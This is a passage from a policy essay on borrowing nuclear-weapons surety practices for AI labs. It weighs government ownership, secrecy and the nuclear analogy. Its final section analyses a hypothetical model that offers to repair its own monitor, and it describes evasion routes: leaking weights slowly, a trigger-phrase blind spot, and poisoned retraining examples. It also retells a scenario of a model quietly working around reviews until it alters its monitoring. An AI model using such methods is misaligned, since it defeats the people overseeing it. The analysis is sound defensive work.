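| Anyone can copy the weights | Guards, clearances and help from counter-intelligence | One successful theft could still be permanent |
| The model is in constant use | Pressure to sell it to the public | Agencies would still depend on it every day |
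| Models change within months | How long the laboratory keeps a model in service | Rivals' models would keep improving |
| Companies build most frontier AI | Control of one laboratory | Other companies would carry on unless the law stopped them |

Government ownership seems to help most with custody. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding that, without government assistance, companies may be unable to keep determined states from stealing weights. But the government could assist companies without owning them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests that it could provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them. A single national project would have more to spend on protection, but it would be a more tempting target, and attackers might start earlier.

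The same caution applies to testing. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that the government help test whether a model could assist someone making weapons of mass destruction, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. A government laboratory would employ experts with security clearances, but a company could get much of the same benefit by giving such experts access to its models.

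Government ownership would do more to reduce the pressure to release AI systems. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that companies, unlike a national or allied project, face pressure from competitors, shareholders and limited cash to deploy quickly, and don't have to bear the harm they cause others. The argument about pressure is convincing, but it is too generous to assume that governments bear the harm they cause, since the Department of Energy left the neighbours of Rocky Flats with plutonium in their soil.

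A government can also have its own reasons to hurry. Forethought observes that if officials justify a national project as a way to beat China, they may find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment. The project would also lose some useful competition, because rival companies have a reason to examine each other's systems and to try to look more responsible.

**Secrecy** would probably increase. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes the Atomic Energy Act as a ready precedent for classifying AI research. Under the "born secret" doctrine associated with that law, information about nuclear weapons is classified from the moment it exists, even if the person who worked it out never worked for the government. A similar rule for AI could keep dangerous methods away from terrorists, but it could also suppress safety research, because a paper on how a model got past its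 monitor can help attackers as well as other developers trying to fix the same flaw.

Secrecy might not even give a laboratory much extra time. According to Hatz's summary, the philosopher Toby Ord studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that AI ideas would leak at a similar rate even with security as good as Los Alamos had. Rival teams would stay close behind, leaving very little time for safety research at the end. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe add that secrecy can badly damage deliberation inside an organisation. The reference laboratory should therefore do its surety work from its first model onwards, and not rely on a lead over its rivals to do it later.

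**A race between states** is the other danger. Forethought thinks that centralising American development might prompt China to centralise too, speed up and try harder to steal model weights. Forethought leans against a single project, mainly because of the concentration of power, but stresses that it is very unsure.

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes government control more firmly. He points out that every big technological revolution brings calls for central management in the name of safety and similar goals. This is a good reason to examine such calls carefully, but it doesn't show that all of them are wrong; few people, for example, want private companies to own nuclear warheads.

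### The argument over the nuclear analogy

Commentators disagree about whether AI resembles nuclear weapons. Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the policy researchers Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn deny that it is a weapon of any kind. Most of this debate concerns treaties and deterrence, so its arguments need to be retested before anyone applies them to a laboratory's internal practices.

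Researchers have often compared AI with nuclear weapons but have largely ignored the people who keep those weapons safe. Hatz sorts the 43 works in her review into four groups, which cover the early years of nuclear technology, international strategy, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. The last group is the closest to surety, but it draws on the regulation of nuclear power and other industries such as aviation, medicines and finance, not on the weapons laboratories.

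Hatz mainly argues that the comparison can help even where the two technologies differ. It supplies concepts, helps identify what won't work, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. All three benefits apply to surety. An AI laboratory can use the distinction between normal and abnormal environments however its model is built, and the sixteen years that bombers spent on alert with known faults are a warning to any organisation.

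But someone who runs a laboratory also needs procedures that work, and Hatz accepts that transferring them directly requires a closer match. Her defence of the analogy therefore justifies studying surety but doesn't show that any particular practice would succeed.

Horowitz and Kahn give three reasons to reject nuclear frameworks for AI:

- AI has far more uses than nuclear technology.
- It has no essential ingredient, like plutonium or enriched uranium, that a group of countries can keep from others.
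- Its strategic value rises gradually with performance, whereas even the oldest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position.

AI's lack of an essential ingredient is a serious problem for a treaty but hardly matters for a laboratory's own safeguards. A laboratory can require two people to approve any copying of its weights whether or not anyone controls the world's chips. The range of uses matters more, because the laboratory has to judge safety separately for each use.

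Horowitz and Kahn's point about gradual value is the strongest objection to borrowing from surety, though they were not writing about surety. Engineers can study a warhead for decades while it still deters, but an AI model kept that long would fall far behind rival models.

Horowitz and Kahn would rather copy bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. That makes sense for AI in medicine or aircraft, but regulators of finished products may never inspect a training cluster. Some other industries face controls earlier. Stix and colleagues report that anyone in the United States who wants to possess certain dangerous germs or toxins must first register with the health department and show that safety and security measures are in place. A similar rule for AI would cover a model before its release, without borrowing from nuclear weapons.

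Gibbons objects to how people use the analogy. She says analysts have neglected three aspects of it: the Manhattan Project framing, command and control, and the comparison between nuclear and AI safety. Officials have embraced the Manhattan Project framing, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons thinks a closer look shows that the government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

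The history of surety supports her. The Manhattan Project was a rushed wartime effort, and the coded locks, numerical limits and ENDS all came later, in the 1960s and 1970s. A government that models its AI laboratory on Los Alamos in 1944 would be copying the weapons programme as it was before it had learned most of what it now knows about safety.

The roundtable's report calls the nuclear analogy "informative and incomplete". Several participants argued that talk of a Manhattan Project hides the fact that the US government isn't the main builder of AI and can't manage the problem through central secrecy or direct control. This objection would be weaker for a government-owned laboratory but would still apply to the rest of the industry. The report advises specifying the system, its function and the human role before judging the risk. Safety groups in the weapons programme do much the same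 when they study a warhead together with its aircraft and crew.

In a paper for the roundtable, Panda cautions that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment" that shows everyone what it can do. After August 1945, nobody doubted that an atomic bomb was dangerous. A laboratory might train a comparably dangerous AI system without noticing, which is a reason to set danger thresholds before training starts.

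Panda also observes that the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, resulted less from the bomb itself than from misperception, poor communication, bad incentives and faulty organisations. If so, aligning the model will not be enough, and the parts of surety that deal with people and organisations may transfer better than the hardware. A country can also adopt those parts on its own. LaRoche and Panda argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

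The historian Adam Tooze distrusts historical analogies because they tend to console. *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026) gives the arms race as an example, since people who invoke it know that the world survived. An analogy with nuclear surety can console in the same way. The United States has never had an accidental nuclear detonation, but this is partly because of luck, such as the wind at Grand Forks, so a laboratory that adopts similar procedures can't assume it will be as safe.

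### When a model proposes a change to its own safeguards

Suppose the reference laboratory's model is repairing software and reports a gap in its own monitoring. The monitor checks outgoing data one hour at a time, so it would miss someone who sent out the weights in tiny pieces over several weeks. To repair it, the model offers 2,000 lines of code that add up outgoing data over a month and 200,000 examples for retraining the AI system that reads the model's logs. In tests, the existing monitor catches 90 of 100 planted violations, and the repaired one catches 99.

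The laboratory should treat the warning and the repair separately. The gap may be real no matter who found it, so the laboratory should enter it in the register of faults with an owner and a deadline. Staff can check it by trying to leak a dummy file slowly. If the file gets out, they can set a strict monthly limit on outgoing data while they decide what to do.

Existing practices also cover the 2,000 lines of code. Two engineers can read that much or, more safely, write their own version from the model's description. The challengers can then attack it, and an authorised person can issue the code that allows it to be installed. The model should have no permission to install anything that monitors it.

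The laboratory should also add the new monitor without removing the old one, and let either one stop a job. If the new one has a hidden blind spot, the old one will still catch its 90 in 100, and the laboratory will have wasted only computing power and time on false alarms. If the new monitor replaced the old one, the same blind spot could leave the laboratory worse off than before. The new monitor will have access to everything in the logs, so it should be able to send out only an alarm.

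The 200,000 examples are much harder to handle. At one minute each, a person would need more than 3,300 hours to read them, or about 83 working weeks. Reading a random 2,000 would take less than a week. But if the model had planted 20 harmful examples among the 200,000, that sample would have only an 18% chance of containing one or more, and the reader might not recognise a harmful example as such.

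The test score doesn't show whether a repair is honest either. An honest model and one preparing to escape might both submit a repair that scores 99. The dishonest repair could ignore any activity containing a certain phrase, and the planted violations would almost certainly not include that phrase.

Stix and colleagues use another hypothetical to describe how such a situation might develop. A developer tells a model to improve AI research, and it cuts training costs to a third, so the developer gives it more freedom. Reviews then slow the model down. Each time it quietly works around one, its success reinforces the habit. Eventually it might alter the monitoring. No laboratory has reported the whole sequence, but every step up to the first workaround would look like good performance.

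Weapons engineers have no practice for dealing with a hazard that can help design its own safeguards, because the hazards they guard against, such as lightning, cannot do this. The nearest case is a trusted insider, and a sensible programme keeps insiders away from decisions about their own supervision. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a version of this for AI research, in which the project's board would set firm limits on the authority of AI systems and human oversight would have to increase as those systems sped up the work. One such limit could bar a model from supplying training data for its own monitor, which would rule out the 200,000 examples.

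That limit is tolerable only while people can build a decent monitor without the model's help. Suppose the best monitor that people can write catches 50 of 100 planted violations by a later model, while one designed by that model catches 99. The two-person rule won't help, because no second person understands the better monitor well enough to vouch for it. Running both monitors would guarantee only the 50 catches made by the one people wrote. At that point the laboratory should keep the later model switched off and go on using an older one that people can still monitor, even if its customers want the new model and a rival country already has a similar one.
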